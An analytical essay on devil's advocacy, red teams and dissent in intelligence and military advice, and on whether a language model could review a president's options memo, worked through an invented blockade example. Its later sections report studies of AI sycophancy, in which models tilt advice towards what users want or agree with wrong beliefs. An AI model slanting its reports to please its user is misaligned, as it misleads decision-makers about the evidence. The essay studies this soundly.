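A devil's advocate is told to argue against the favoured option, whatever he or she thinks of it. The Catholic Church created the office in the sixteenth century to find fault with candidates for sainthood. American intelligence tried to create its own devil's advocates after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. As Marchio recounts in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis* (2023), an official report two days before the war called major fighting unlikely. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted analysis to include an "automatic challenge" to the consensus.

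His staff took about a year to produce a proposal, and most of the managers they interviewed were against it. Some said that a critic known to be playing a role drifts towards extreme positions. Others asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with a second opinion that the agencies did not believe. George Carver, who ran the system of national intelligence officers, thought it rash to assume that majorities are always wrong. Richard Shryock, who had led the inquiry into the 1973 failure, wanted the critic to help analysts rather than address policymakers, and thought a fresh outlook mattered more than expert knowledge. The staff also noticed that managers preferred the versions least likely to have any effect.

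By February 1975 the plan had shrunk to having a senior officer follow an unusually important or controversial paper from start to finish and report in writing. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the plan. Israel did set up a devil's advocate office in its military intelligence after the 1973 war, and still had one when Hamas's attack surprised the country in October 2023.

The role of devil's advocate can also neutralise a sincere critic. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, opposed escalation in Vietnam, and the Johnson White House encouraged him to take that role. James Thomson, a former official, wrote in 1968 that this suited everybody. While the escalation continued, Ball felt he had spoken up and the others felt they had heard the other side.

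A red team is a group that attacks a plan or plays the enemy, usually while the planners are still at work. It needs to see the plan, and it needs a commander who wants to hear the result. Two days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the director of central intelligence ordered the creation of a Red Cell to write memoranda that would provoke thought rather than give an authoritative view. The UK Ministry of Defence publishes a *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), now in at least its third edition.

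The best-known failure of red-teaming is Millennium Challenge, an American war game held in 2002. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy forces in the Persian Gulf and sank much of the American fleet in the opening attack with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted his moves because thousands of troops were waiting to practise the later stages, and Van Riper gave up his command. The episode shows that a red team can do little if the people it embarrasses also write the rules.

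Hardly anyone measures whether such methods work. Girven, Bruce and a colleague at the research institute RAND found that American intelligence agencies do not systematically evaluate them. In their pilot study, papers that used these and similar techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes, which is useful but doesn't make them more accurate.

Competing analysis goes further by having a second team write its own estimate from the same evidence. In 1975 the president's board of outside advisers on intelligence asked for this to be done on Soviet strategic weapons. Colby put them off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Serving analysts formed the A teams, and Bush and a committee of the board chose outsiders for three B teams. By Marchio's account, the two that dealt with air defences and missile accuracy worked constructively and without publicity. The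 third, under the historian Richard Pipes, took on the much broader question of Soviet aims. It produced a long polemic against the A team, which someone promptly leaked to help the campaign against détente. Intelligence officers now remember the exercise as a classic case of politicisation. The contrast suggests that competing analysis works better on narrow technical questions, and that whoever picks the challengers can largely decide what they will find.

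### Dissent from below

The procedures described so far rely on a senior official asking for criticism. A dissent channel lets staff offer it without being asked. The State Department created one in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats could send objections to the department's policy planners, who had to reply, and the rules forbade reprisals. Most such messages come after a policy is in place, when it is hardest to change.

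The State Department's dissent channel can get a warning to top officials, as the Joint Chiefs' statutory right to dissent can, but it cannot make them act on it. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, forwarded a protest by 20 officials against the US government's silence over the Pakistani army's killing of civilians. President Nixon kept the policy, and Blood soon lost his post. In July 2021, 23 diplomats in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. Officials said the Secretary of State had read the message, but a month later the Taliban held Kabul and the evacuation was in chaos.

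Britain made it everyone's duty to challenge advice. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into the Iraq war reported in 2016 that the government had been prone to groupthink and had planned poorly for the period after the fighting. The UK Ministry of Defence turned the inquiry's lessons into *The Good Operation* (2018), a handbook for officials who plan operations. It tells them to bring in red teams and outside views, and to worry if politics is setting the timetable or if everyone is assuming the best case.

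An appended guide to "reasonable challenge" applies to all ranks. Challengers should speak early, give their evidence and pick a suitable moment, often in a private talk or a small meeting. They don't need to have a solution. The people they challenge must explain why if they reject the challenge, and must never belittle or sideline challengers, even afterwards. Once the decision is made, challengers should accept it and use the whistleblowing process only for matters of regularity or propriety.

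This is sensible advice, but the guide names nobody to enforce it and sets no penalty for a superior who ignores it. It is also written for officials, although Chilcot had criticised the prime minister, Tony Blair, for sidelining the cabinet. *Iraq inquiry chair Sir John Chilcot calls on senior civil servants* (Foster, 2016) reports that Chilcot told MPs that top officials should "take their courage in both hands" and challenge ministers more. A major is far less senior than these officials and probably needs more than a handbook to challenge a superior.

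### Does the dissenter have to mean it?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether an appointed critic works as well as a real one. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, each participant sat behind a partition and discussed a personal injury case by computer with three others, whose messages the researchers had written in advance. Everyone favoured low compensation at the start. In some groups the others all agreed, but in the rest one of them argued for a high sum. This person's arguments were always the same, but some participants believed they were the person's own opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate.

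Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more ideas of their own and weighed both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group did not know, one who disagreed with the assigned position, and one who openly believed it. An accomplice typed the same script in every case. Only the sincere dissenter led people to propose more and better solutions to a management problem; even the devil's advocate who believed the assigned position did not. Nemeth argues that people do not engage with someone who is playing a part because there is no point in trying to change that person's mind.

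These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether anyone reached a correct decision. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) found a similar result with more experienced people, 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real disagreement within a group did more than devil's advocacy to stop the group from seeking out only information that supported the option it already preferred.

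Assigned dissent may still be better than none. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise two decades of research in which devil's advocacy worked better than accepting an expert's recommendation. That comparison is more relevant if everyone in the room already agrees. The risk for a president, as Thomson described, is that a ritual objection leaves people more confident than before.

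### Language models as devil's advocates

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, suggested that a language model could avoid the problem because it can argue the other side without putting any group member at risk. They had 120 small groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with advice from a separate, deliberately flawed prediction program. GPT-3.5, which is now long outdated, challenged the program's advice or the majority's opinion, either once at the start or throughout the discussion.

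Of the four versions, only the one that kept arguing against the program's advice significantly improved accuracy. The gain was small (0.135 standard deviations) and only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Challenging the majority, the classic job of a devil's advocate, had no significant effect on accuracy. The groups that did best gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings, so a leader's satisfaction may be a poor guide to whether a reviewer is useful.

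A newer experiment found a much larger effect. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three strangers to pick the best of three job candidates. Each member had facts the others lacked, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so a group could find the right answer only by pooling them. In 92 of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat without knowing the facts or the answer. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too fast. Of these groups, 52 agreed on the right candidate (57%), compared with 15 of the 46 groups without GPT-5 (33%). The success rate was the same whether the model wrote to everyone or to each member privately.

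The experiment doesn't show how much the devil's advocacy contributed, because the model used all three methods. The task also had a correct answer, which decisions on war often lack, and nobody in the group outranked anyone else.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested AI dissent in groups whose members differed in rank. They put 96 Koreans into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", gave the two sides different goals, and told the juniors that the seniors' evaluations would affect their pay. Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o raised its own counterarguments every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send it objections privately, and the model reworded them and posted them as its own.

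The counterarguments raised the juniors' rating of the overall experience from 3.8 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. The secret relay lowered their sense of safety from about 4.3 to 3.2, although the researchers had expected it to protect them. The juniors also watched the seniors dismiss their ideas because they seemed to come from a machine. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior explained. Across the experiment, about 80% of decisions matched what the seniors wanted.

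Each version had only 12 juniors, and they were playing roles. Still, this is the closest of the three experiments to a staff officer facing generals, and it suggests that hiding human dissent behind a machine can weaken it.

### What a machine challenger might add and lack

A model has no promotion to lose, so it can raise an objection that might end a colonel's career. Lee and colleagues' results give this some support, since juniors felt less alone when the model also disagreed. But a critic with no career at stake can still be biased. The outsiders on Pipes's team had no jobs in the intelligence agencies to protect, yet their report was slanted. Whoever chooses and instructs the model could also slant its criticism.

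AI has a clearer advantage in cost. Colby's staff estimated that a full challenge office would have to be as large as the existing system of national intelligence officers, which helps to explain why the final plan covered only exceptional papers. A model could read every draft of every options paper and flag that the sentence about the navy's endurance had disappeared between the second version and the third. None of these experiments tested this on a real series of drafts. Staff might also stop reading a model's comments if it objects to everything. Córdova and colleagues had their model stay silent unless it scored an intervention above 70 out of 100 for likely usefulness, partly to avoid interrupting too often.

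An AI model has no stake in the outcome. If Nemeth is right, a dissenter's influence comes partly from visible conviction and the courage to speak, and a model told to object shows neither. People might treat it as another devil's advocate, or they might judge its arguments on their merits because they don't suspect it of ambition. None of the three experiments compared a model's objection with the same objection from a person who believed it.

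An AI that challenges advice also has little standing, and Lee and colleagues observed senior participants ignoring one. A general who disagrees, by contrast, can testify to Congress or resign, and a president has to take that into account.

The last gap is private knowledge, because a model given only the finished paper lacks anything left out of it, such as an objection the logisticians raised three weeks earlier or a remark an allied minister made on the telephone. Córdova and colleagues' experiment offers some encouragement, because their model had none of the private facts and still helped groups that had to pool them to choose the best candidate. When the model addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about that candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without it. But the members were strangers who would earn a bonus if they all chose correctly, so they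 had every reason to share what they knew, unlike an officer who has left something out on purpose.

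## What would an AI review of a recommendation consist of?

No government appears to have published a procedure for using AI to review military advice. The closest official plan concerns intelligence reports. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that AI "coworkers" would help the agency's analysts draft and edit, and "compare drafts against tradecraft standards", according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

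Tradecraft standards are rules for sound analysis. Congress demanded them after the intelligence agencies wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, express uncertainty in fixed terms, separate information from assumptions and judgements, consider alternatives, and explain any change from what they wrote before. The standards do not bind a commander who recommends a course of action, but they cover much of what a reviewer would need to check. A review based on them, with a few additions, would have eight steps.

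| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Gather the file | Drafts, comments from other offices, intelligence reports, staff calculations | An index, with a list of gaps |
| Extract the claims | Every draft | Separate facts, assumptions, judgements and probabilities |
| Trace the claims | The claims and the sources | The passage that supports each claim, or a note that none does |
| Compare the drafts | All versions in order | Each caveat that vanished or changed, and at what stage |
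| Look for missing options | The leader's stated aim and the options in each draft | A few plausible options left out, with any recorded reason |
| Compare past cases | Cases chosen by a stated rule | Their outcomes, and how each differs from the present case |
| Restate the dissent | Objections in the file | The strongest objection, with its evidence |
| Report | The findings | About a page, for readers named in advance |

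### The blockade memo

Suppose the hostile government in the strait keeps seizing merchant ships, and the president asks whether a naval blockade of its ports would make it release the ships. (The figures in this example are invented.) In a first draft, planners at the combatant command estimate a 55 per cent chance that a blockade would free the ships within 60 days, if a neighbouring country stops fuel from crossing the land border. An action officer on the Joint Staff shortens this to "a blockade is likely to free the ships". Somebody writes in the covering memorandum for the president that the armed forces have "high confidence" that a blockade will free the ships.

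Nobody in this chain necessarily lied. On ODNI's scale, "roughly even chance" covers 45 to 55 per cent and "likely" covers 55 to 80. The planners' figure of 55 per cent is on the boundary, so the action officer could defend either term. But a reader who sees only "likely" cannot tell whether the estimate was 55 per cent or 80. The word may not have made the president more optimistic, though. In a CIA survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, people agreed fairly well on what "likely" meant, but the policy officers consistently gave such expressions lower probabilities than the analysts did.

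The change to "high confidence" does more damage, because it replaces the likelihood of success with a term that, in intelligence writing, describes the evidence behind an estimate. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 per cent. The planners may likewise have had excellent evidence for their 55 per cent, but the president will probably take "high confidence" to mean that the blockade will almost certainly work. If the president reads it as 90 per cent, the apparent risk of failure falls from 45 per cent to 10 per cent.

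ODNI tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. In a study released in 2024, the National Intelligence University found that such sentences had confused senior readers and that the agencies disagreed about what confidence levels meant. It gives the example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia and then expresses low confidence in that judgement, which makes no sense. An action officer who has never had to follow these rules is even more likely to confuse likelihood with confidence.

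### Working through the memo

The AI reviewer first needs the file on the recommendation, and some of it will be missing. The most secret reports may be on a network that the model cannot reach, and staff who know that it will read every version may start doing their real drafting elsewhere. The file's index should therefore list known gaps, such as a comment from the logisticians that was mentioned in an email but never attached.

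Next the model separates the claims and labels each as fact or judgement. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), an American intelligence analyst, illustrates the difference with a surveillance report. It is a fact that a suspect drove through red lights and the wrong way up a one-way street, but a judgement that the suspect was driving "evasively". McMahon wants any AI tool to keep the two apart and give the basis for each judgement.

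The most important assumption in the blockade memo is that the neighbour will close the border, which the planners stated and the action officer cut. Suppose the intelligence agencies put the chance of closure at 60 per cent, and an annex to the first draft gives the blockade only a 20 per cent chance of success if the border stays open. The overall chance of success is then 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 41 per cent, which ODNI would describe as "unlikely". The covering memorandum therefore expresses high confidence in a blockade that, on these figures, will probably fail.

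The main danger in this step is false precision. If the planners never estimated the chance of success with an open border, the model should prompt them for a figure, because readers would mistake any number it supplied for a professional estimate. People in the CIA survey disagreed about what "possible", "might" and "we believe" meant, so any percentages the model substituted for such phrases would be guesses.

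Tracing is easier to check, at least if the model quotes the exact passage behind each claim. Suppose the memorandum says the navy can operate for 90 days. The logistics table behind that claim gives this figure only if ships can resupply in an allied port, and the ally has not agreed. A reader can confirm this in a minute. But tracing cannot show whether the source was written honestly. Gallitelli (2025) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that American units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors. An AI reviewer in 1967 would have found a report behind every one of those body counts. At best, it could have compared them with evidence that was not written to please those superiors, such as captured documents.

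Ordinary software can already list every word that changed between two drafts. Most of those changes are harmless, and a language model is useful for picking out the few that alter the meaning. It will sometimes pick wrongly. The officer who wrote "high confidence" may have had good reason to be more optimistic, perhaps because a new intelligence report arrived between the second draft and the third. The reviewer should look for such a reason in the file and, if it finds none, ask for one. ODNI already expects intelligence analysts to explain changes of this kind.

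The comparison may also show that an option in the first draft, such as a plan to stop only fuel tankers, is missing from the final version, and the reviewer can report this. Options that nobody wrote down are harder to find. A model will produce as many as anyone asks for, but most will be impractical, and a list of 30 would make the one worth considering hard to spot. A sensible limit would be two or three that could serve the president's stated aim and pass the planners' own tests of feasibility and risk.

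A reviewer could most easily mislead when citing past cases. In October 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba, and within days the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles, though President Kennedy also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. From 1966 to 1975 the Royal Navy kept oil from reaching Rhodesia through the port of Beira in Mozambique, but Rhodesia got its oil by other routes, largely through South Africa. The open land border makes Rhodesia look like the better match, but a supporter of the blockade would choose Cuba. If the reviewer finds five comparable blockades and three worked, the success rate is 60 per cent, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 95 per cent, which is too wide to be of much use to the president. More data exist on battles, and Gallitelli cites a database of 752 fought between 1904 and 1991,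 but adds that even there nobody can reliably put numbers on morale or leadership.

The reviewer then sets out the strongest objection in the file and names the office that holds it. If the logisticians think the navy will run short of ships after 45 days, the president should see the strongest version of their argument. Naming the office matters because, as Nemeth's experiments suggested, people engage more with dissent that somebody believes. If nobody objected, the reviewer should record that and not invent an objection.

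Finally, the findings go to readers chosen before the review began. Choosing them is a question of control as much as procedure, because officials could use a record of who changed which sentence to look for disloyal staff. Marcus's *Tulsi Gabbard demanding access to intel agency emails to find spies* describes allegations that a team under the Director of National Intelligence sought intelligence agencies' emails and chat logs so that AI tools could screen them for opponents of the administration's agenda. The team's official task was to root out politicisation, according to AP, and Gabbard closed it after less than a year.

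The whole report on the blockade could be a few lines long. The staff's own figures imply a 41 per cent chance of success, or 55 per cent if the neighbour closes its border. The file contains no new evidence to justify "high confidence". The navy can sustain the blockade for 90 days only if it can use a port that the ally has not offered. A plan to stop just fuel tankers appears only in the first draft. The report would give the president four specific things to ask about, without settling whether to order a blockade.

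### How many of the warnings would be right?

A reviewer that finds real distortions will also raise false alarms. Suppose it reads 100 recommendations, 20 of them distorted, and flags 16 of those 20 along with 12 of the 80 sound ones. These numbers are also illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Distorted | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 68 | 72 |
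| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

This reviewer catches 80 per cent of the distortions and passes 85 per cent of the sound papers, but only 16 of its 28 flags, or 57 per cent, are right. The absence of a flag is more informative, because it lowers the chance that a paper is distorted from 20 per cent before the review to about 6 per cent (4 in 72).

The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common distortion is. If only 5 of the 100 papers were distorted, the same reviewer would catch 4 and wrongly flag about 14, so only 22 per cent of its flags would be right. If 50 were distorted, the figure would be 84 per cent. A reviewer that deterred staff from shading their advice would therefore seem to get worse, because a larger share of its flags would be false.

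A longer paper is more likely to draw a false objection. If a reviewer wrongly objects to 2 per cent of sound claims, and its errors are independent, the chance that it raises at least one false objection to a sound memorandum with 40 claims is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. The reviewer would therefore need to report to the leader only objections that could change the decision, and send the rest to the drafters.

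Whether 57 per cent is good enough depends on how long it takes to check a flag. An aide can compare two versions of a sentence in minutes, so even a reviewer that was usually wrong might be worth having before a war. But planners may need days to work out whether a missing option is feasible, and in a fast crisis they may not have that long.

A defence ministry could estimate the error rates before relying on such a system. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) shows one way to do this. The researchers planted defects in cyber-security analysts' reports and checked whether language models' comments identified them. In some reports they deleted words such as "because" and "therefore", so that the conclusions no longer had visible reasons. In another, the writer dismissed a possible attack simply because the same kind of traffic occurs in routine operations. A ministry could plant similar flaws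 in old options papers. The results would probably overstate the system's accuracy, since an experienced officer who wants to steer a president will distort the advice more subtly. The test also wouldn't measure how many real recommendations are distorted, which the calculation needs.

### Proposals for AI at the top of government

Most published proposals for AI at this level concern planning, or producing options, more than reviewing options that others have produced. CSIS's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council*, which Benjamin Jensen and Jose Macias wrote for the presidential transition of 2024–25, covers both. It proposes archiving the council's decision memos and "summaries of conclusions", which chart the main debates between departments, and adapting a language model to them. The model could then summarise past debates and draft questions for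 each department, both of which would help a reviewer. It would also plan, by generating menus of policy options and "playbooks" for joint action. The paper also proposes testing a strategy against AI-generated scenarios, which could serve either planning or review.

The archive might be less useful for review than it seems. A summary of conclusions is likely to cover most fully what officials agreed, and may give a rejected objection half a sentence or nothing. A model adapted to these records could treat the recorded consensus as the whole debate. Earlier drafts and the comments on them would be more useful.

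In an Australian-funded research project on AI and decisions to go to war, the philosopher Karina Vold looks for ways AI could support senior commanders' intuition when they advise on the use of force. She leaves it to others to weigh the benefits against the risks. One way is to limit the courses of action under consideration. A model would take in terrain, weather, the state of both sides' forces and the civilians in the area, then rank the options so that a hurried staff could concentrate on the best few. This is planning, and it conflicts with review, because a reviewer looks for options that were dropped too early. If the same model did both jobs, it might overlook the same option both times.

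Vold also suggests diagrams and other aids to help commanders picture how an operation might unfold. These again mainly help with planning, although a simple chart showing how far the blockade depends on the neighbour's border would improve most memos. Her last suggestion is to check the condition of the people rather than the quality of the paper, by monitoring fatigue with, for example, watches or rings that track sleep and heart rate. Fatigue is a real problem, since leaders often make these decisions after several nights of little sleep, but monitoring it requires intimate data and the wearer's consent. A president might reasonably not want anyone to keep a record of how tired they were on the night of a strike.

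Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes describe a use of AI that is closer to review. In a brief in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine 2025), they argue that AI could strengthen leaders' "security dilemma sensibility" in a nuclear crisis, meaning their acceptance that an adversary may be acting out of fear and that their own actions may have helped to cause it. They explored the idea through thought experiments about the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for a real attack. The thought experiments illustrate how AI could help, but they don't test whether it does.

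In the blockade case, the planners might assume that the hostile government is seizing ships to extort concessions. Suppose the file shows that the seizures began a week after a second American aircraft carrier arrived. A model could point out the timing and offer another explanation, that the government expects an attack and wants hostages. If that is right, a blockade could make it less willing to release the ships. Wheeler and Holmes warn against letting data displace personal diplomacy, and a Scimex summary of their work notes that AI cannot itself experience fear or trust. This seems less serious for a reviewer, which only has to detect that the planners considered one motive and ignored another. A greater risk is that the model would offer the sympathetic reading every time, even though some governments seize ships because they expect to go unpunished.

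### The shortage of data

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, give a general reason to doubt all such proposals. They divide a decision into parts, and the two that matter most here are prediction and judgement. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether the blockade would work. Judgement settles what the outcomes are worth, such as how much risk of war the president should accept to free the ships. Machines have made prediction easier, but only where good data is plentiful. They argue that in war, reliable data is scarce and the problems are ambiguous. They expect automation to do well in logistics and administration, where data is plentiful and the goals are clear. They think people and machines should work together on intelligence and planning, but that strategy and command should stay with people, because the data is thin and the judgements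 are hard.

Lindsay takes the argument further in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. AI needs many opportunities for training, but war is rare and unpredictable. Goldfarb and Lindsay also point out that if a model becomes good at solving one problem, a clever opponent will try to change the problem. For example, a government under blockade will look for trucks to bring in goods by land.

The objection barely applies to factual checking. In 2020, Goldfarb and Lindsay had in mind systems that learn to predict from large numbers of similar examples. A current language model does not need data from many past blockades to detect that "high confidence" does not mean 55 per cent, or that a table's 90-day figure depends on a condition. The evidence is all in the file, and the standard is clear. This work is closer to administration than to strategy in Goldfarb and Lindsay's own scheme.

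Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, stress that language models produce probable text and are not designed to seek the truth. That is a good reason to demand exact quotations when a model checks facts, so that a person can compare them with the source. Omissions are more worrying, because if the model fails to give a warning, there is no quotation to check.

There is also evidence that AI models have trouble expressing uncertainty, which is what went wrong in the blockade memo. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, describes an evaluation in which models produced well-organised drafts, but none wrote acceptable reports on hard cases, such as telling apart hacking groups with similar methods. One problem was conveying confidence without misleading the reader. This result should lower expectations for an AI reviewer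 only somewhat, because writing such a report is harder than checking one sentence against another, and newer models have come out since.

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to reach a correct conclusion from its ability to maintain it under pressure, and suggests that the most capable models may be less stable when someone frames the same analysis in another reasonable way. If so, a ministry that chose its reviewer by the usual test scores could end up with an unreliable one. It could partly address this by running each review several times with differently worded instructions and reporting any findings that changed.

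The objection is much stronger for forecasts. A reviewer can establish that the planners wrote 55 per cent and that the figure fits their other estimates, but it has no comparable way to show that they should have written 40. The philosopher Neil Renic concludes that optimism about AI's help in judging whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success, and how likely it is to escalate, is largely misplaced. Both questions seem well suited to machine calculation, but he argues that no analyst can escape the limits of foresight in war. Better models may still forecast somewhat better than a tired staff, but it would take a long time to find out because there are so few wars to score them on.

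Judging aims is a separate matter, and the best evidence on it comes from planners who have used AI. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) describes how he and his colleagues used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven system, to work on a campaign plan at U.S. Forces Japan. The headquarters prepares forces for war, manages an alliance and carries out policy, often at the same time. The models quickly produced many orderly accounts of the headquarters' purpose, but each failed somewhere, usually by putting one role above the others. The planners found these failures useful, and they advised the commander to stop looking for a single purpose and keep three roles with separate priorities.

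Denzel concludes that AI can help to identify a hard choice but cannot make it, since priority "is not discovered in the data, but asserted by an authority". This is one participant's account, and models have improved since, but the argument doesn't depend on how good they are. A future model might rank the aims of a blockade more thoughtfully than any adviser, and it would still have no right to decide how many sailors' lives the captured ships are worth. Goldfarb and Lindsay are therefore right that people should set the aims, though the shortage of data is only a small part of the reason.

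Denzel's method could still improve a review. He wants staffs to show commanders several ways of framing a problem and where each one fails. A reviewer could test the blockade against each aim the president might have. A negotiated exchange might be better for getting the crews home, and escorts might be better for keeping the strait open. The blockade may be the best option only if the aim is to weaken the hostile government, and in that case the planners, by recommending it, have chosen the president's goal as well as the means.

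## Would an AI reviewer be impartial?

An AI system has no career to protect, but its findings can still be biased. They can favour the views of the person asking, because developers train models partly on users' approval. They can also reflect opinions that the model picked up from its training data or its developer. The office that writes the model's instructions and chooses its documents can bias the result too, without changing the model. A president who reads a one-page review would have trouble detecting any of these biases.

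*How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a TIME report that President Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, when Musk visited the Oval Office in December 2025. American forces were then attacking boats that Trump said were smuggling drugs from Venezuela, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the following month, and crowds did celebrate. Officials say he came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

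Grok's answer was right, but it is not evidence of impartiality, because a flattering model would have given the same answer as an honest one. Their answers would differ only when the truth was unwelcome. Trump's question also covered only the first reaction to the capture, and a review would have needed to cover what came after the celebrations.

### Leaning towards the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear, comes partly from training. Developers adjust a model to earn higher ratings from people, and people often like answers that agree with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests from 2025 on models that are now old. In one test, a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong belief 64 per cent of the time on average, with a range from 47 to 95 per cent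 across seven model families.

Their own experiment, at Princeton, tested how such agreement affects users. They asked 557 people to find the hidden rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. All three numbers had to be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence, and between rounds GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that fitted the rule. When the chatbot took its sequences from a random list, 29.5 per cent of people found the rule. Only 5.9 per cent found it with the chatbot's default behaviour, which was no better than when the researchers told the chatbot to confirm every guess (8.4 per cent). The default chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic versions did.

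Even a perfectly logical user can be misled in this way. Suppose that 50 possible sequences fit "increases by two" and 5,000 fit "all even". A user who thinks the chatbot picked 8-10-12 at random from the valid sequences should consider it 100 times more probable under the narrow rule (1 in 50 against 1 in 5,000), and so grow more confident in that rule. But the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because the user had already proposed the narrow rule, so the example isn't evidence for either rule. Something similar could happen when an AI reviewer looks for past cases. A planner who tells the model that blockades work against small countries might get four examples of successful blockades and count each one as independent support.

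In March 2026, Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* cited the Princeton result as a warning to the Pentagon and found little evidence that the department was monitoring how language models affected its users. But the Princeton experiment was a five-minute number game with online volunteers, which is very different from staff work, and a larger experiment had more reassuring results.

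Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as choosing investments, forecasting share prices and judging public policies. Participants stated which way they were leaning before either talking to a chatbot or deciding without one. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, raising 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. Chatbot users also became slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82 per cent had expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

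A version instructed to be more flattering weakened the effect but still did not push people further apart than having no chatbot did. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies. Their chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and they found no sign that models were becoming more sycophantic over time.

The most likely reason the experiments had different results is that the chatbots supplied different information. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot gave people facts and some counterarguments, and opinions converged most when it offered more of both. In the Princeton experiment, people had only a few examples, which the default chatbot seems to have chosen to fit what they already believed. People grew more confident in both experiments, but they had good reason to only in Conlon and Schwardmann's. This suggests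 that an AI reviewer should be required to report the evidence against the leader's preferred option, however politely it does so.

None of these participants was a head of government. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". Presidents have always had flatterers, but this apparent authority is new. A president knows that an aide who agrees wants to keep the job, whereas an AI's agreement looks like a disinterested second opinion, so the president may count one view twice. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seem to have allowed for some flattery, and those who used AI at least weekly benefited more from the chatbot's advice. A president who reads a printed summary of an AI review would have little chance to learn how much to discount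 it.

### Why it is not enough to see through the flattery

In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, the economists Egorov and Sonin (2026) model what happens when users do discount an AI's advice. The AI in their model knows more than the user about a fact that matters to them. It is rewarded partly for accuracy and partly for how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. This differs from the bias in Crawford and Sobel's model, where the adviser prefers a different decision from the leader.

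The blockade can illustrate the mechanism, with a formula and figures invented for the purpose. Let θ be the chance of success that the evidence supports, t the figure the president would like to hear, and w the weight that the AI gives to pleasing the president, from 0 to 1. If the AI tries to keep its report, m, close to both figures, and its losses grow with the square of each gap, its best report is

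m = (1 − w)θ + wt

Suppose the president hopes for 80 per cent and w is 0.5. If the evidence supports 40 per cent, the AI reports 60. If the evidence supports 60 per cent, it reports 70. A 20-point difference in the evidence becomes a 10-point difference in the report, so the advice is less responsive to the facts.

A president who knows about the slant can reverse it by doubling the report and subtracting 80. That would work if the reports were exact, but a model may report 57 in one run and 63 in the next, and doubling the report also doubles this random error. In general, the correction divides the random error by 1 − w.

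| Weight on pleasing (w) | Report if the evidence supports 40% | Report if the evidence supports 60% | Typical error after correction, if reports vary by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
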